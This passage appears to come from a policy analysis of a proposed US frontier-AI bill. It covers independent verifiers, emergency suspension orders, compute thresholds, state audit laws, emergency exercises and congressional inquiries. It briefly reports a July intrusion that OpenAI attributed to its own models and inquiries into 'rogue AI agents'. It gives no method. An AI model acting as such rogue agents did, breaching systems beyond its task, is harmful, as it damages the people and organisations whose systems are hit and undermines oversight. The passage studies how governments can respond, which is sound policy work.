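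Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization". This verifier would continuously assess their safety practices, including their internal use of models, and report to the government at least every six months. It is the closest the bill comes to on-site inspectors. The verifier would have timely access to staff, systems and records, and any security restrictions on that access would have to be narrow. After an incident, the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment from a verifier that already knew the company, which would reduce the time needed to obtain evidence and run tests.

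The developer hires its own verifier, which creates a conflict of interest. To address this, the bill would require verifiers to show that they are independent of the AI industry, and the Government Accountability Office would check the whole market every year. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it assessed turned out to be unsafe, unless it had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix, so it would have a strong reason to report problems. But the bill would also protect verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, leaving loss of the licence as the main penalty they face.

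#### Emergency orders under the bill

The bill described in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) would require a verifier that concludes a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could ask for an expedited hearing. These powers would help officials decide faster, mostly because they wouldn't have to improvise a legal basis, as they did with Anthropic's models in June.

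The bill would also require each order to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, which the June letter did not do. These orders would become the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But the June letter relied on export controls and the risk of use by foreign military intelligence, so a future Secretary might argue that the bill still allowed restrictions of that kind.

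An emergency order requires a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The July intrusion fell far short of that threshold. If the bill had been in force, the government might have learned of the trouble by 8 July, three days before the breach, but had no grounds to order a halt. A phone call from the Under Secretary might have persuaded OpenAI to stop, but the bill doesn't require one.

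#### Too early, too late and too little

The bill is designed to avoid locking in today's testing methods. Officials would review the minimum requirements for developers every year, and a verifier could lose its licence if new technology made its methods obsolete. The bill is much more rigid about which models it covers: those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The Under Secretary could raise that threshold but not lower it. The bill directs the Under Secretary to consider improvements in efficiency, but these are a reason to lower the threshold, because they let developers build an equally dangerous model with less computing.

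It would also start slowly. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027 and the Under Secretary took the full 180 days to write the licensing rules, developers wouldn't need a verifier until mid-2028 at the earliest.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill would override state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The bill does let members of the public report incidents confidentially, but early reports will often have to come from employees, who would also need protection from being fired.

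### Annual audits

In July 2026, Illinois adopted SB 315, which will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster says it is the first state law to do so. Trahan's office names it, along with California's and New York's laws, among the state laws that the FRONTIER Act is aimed at. The FRONTIER Act would also require an annual audit, but if Congress passed it and a court later struck down that part, there might be no audit requirement at the state or federal level.

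An annual audit would speed up an emergency response only indirectly, mainly by providing a baseline. Investigators who know what a developer's safeguards looked like beforehand can concentrate on what has changed, which would save some time in obtaining evidence and testing.

The baseline from an annual audit goes out of date quickly. If an incident happens at a random point in the year, the last audit will be about six months old on average. At the pace the AI Security Institute estimated in February, the length of hacking task that models can complete grows about 2.4-fold in six months. With six-monthly reports, the last report would be three months old on average, and the growth would be about 1.6-fold. Findings about a company's practices, such as who may stop a test at night, should stay accurate for longer than findings about a model.

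Auditors' findings also have to reach somebody who can use them. Arnold and Llerena point out that some state laws restrict how states share companies' assessments of their internal AI use. A federal agency investigating an incident might therefore not see an assessment that could help it, even though a state already has it.

### Emergency exercises

Nuclear plants hold a full emergency exercise with state and local authorities every two years. If AI exercises like RAND's included developers, cloud companies and likely victims, participants would learn beforehand whom to call and who has the authority to act. They could then report an incident, decide how to respond and stop it faster.

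A useful exercise can be small. One test message on a Thursday evening would have shown Services Australia, for almost no money, how long a warning could go unread in its security inbox. A regulator could also phone a data centre at 2 a.m. and time how long it takes to reach someone who can disconnect the right servers. Large exercises cost more and take engineers away from their work, and participants may learn to handle only the scenario they have practised. Changing the scenario each time and not announcing the date would reduce that risk.

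### A congressional inquiry

Congress can put company executives under oath, which the European AI Office generally can't. Public Citizen and other groups called for an immediate investigation in *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026), ten days after OpenAI said its models were responsible for the July intrusion. In late September, Toh (2026) of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, set out a plan in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*. Toh wants the government to examine systemic failures to inform meaningful regulation, which is a broader task than finding out what one company did in July.

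An inquiry of that kind could shorten the time between an incident and a better law, the delay in Marchant's pacing problem. It could also establish facts that companies don't volunteer. It would not shorten any step in responding to an incident.

So far Congress has used its powers sparingly. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation and gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions and hand over records, as The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* reports. Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September, 71 days after OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined an invitation to the hearing, according to Liu.

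House Democrats have asked for the heads of the largest AI companies to testify under oath about what caused the incidents and what rules would prevent another. But The Next Web notes that members of the minority party can't call a hearing or issue a subpoena. In 2025, Representative Ted Lieu had argued in the *Los Angeles Times* for a permanent House select committee on AI with its own staff and the power to put witnesses under oath (Lieu, 2025). Staff who already knew the subject could prepare a hearing faster than the staff of a subcommittee that mainly handles disaster management. The committee would still need the majority's agreement to compel a witness, and an inquiry that starts under one majority may not survive the next election.
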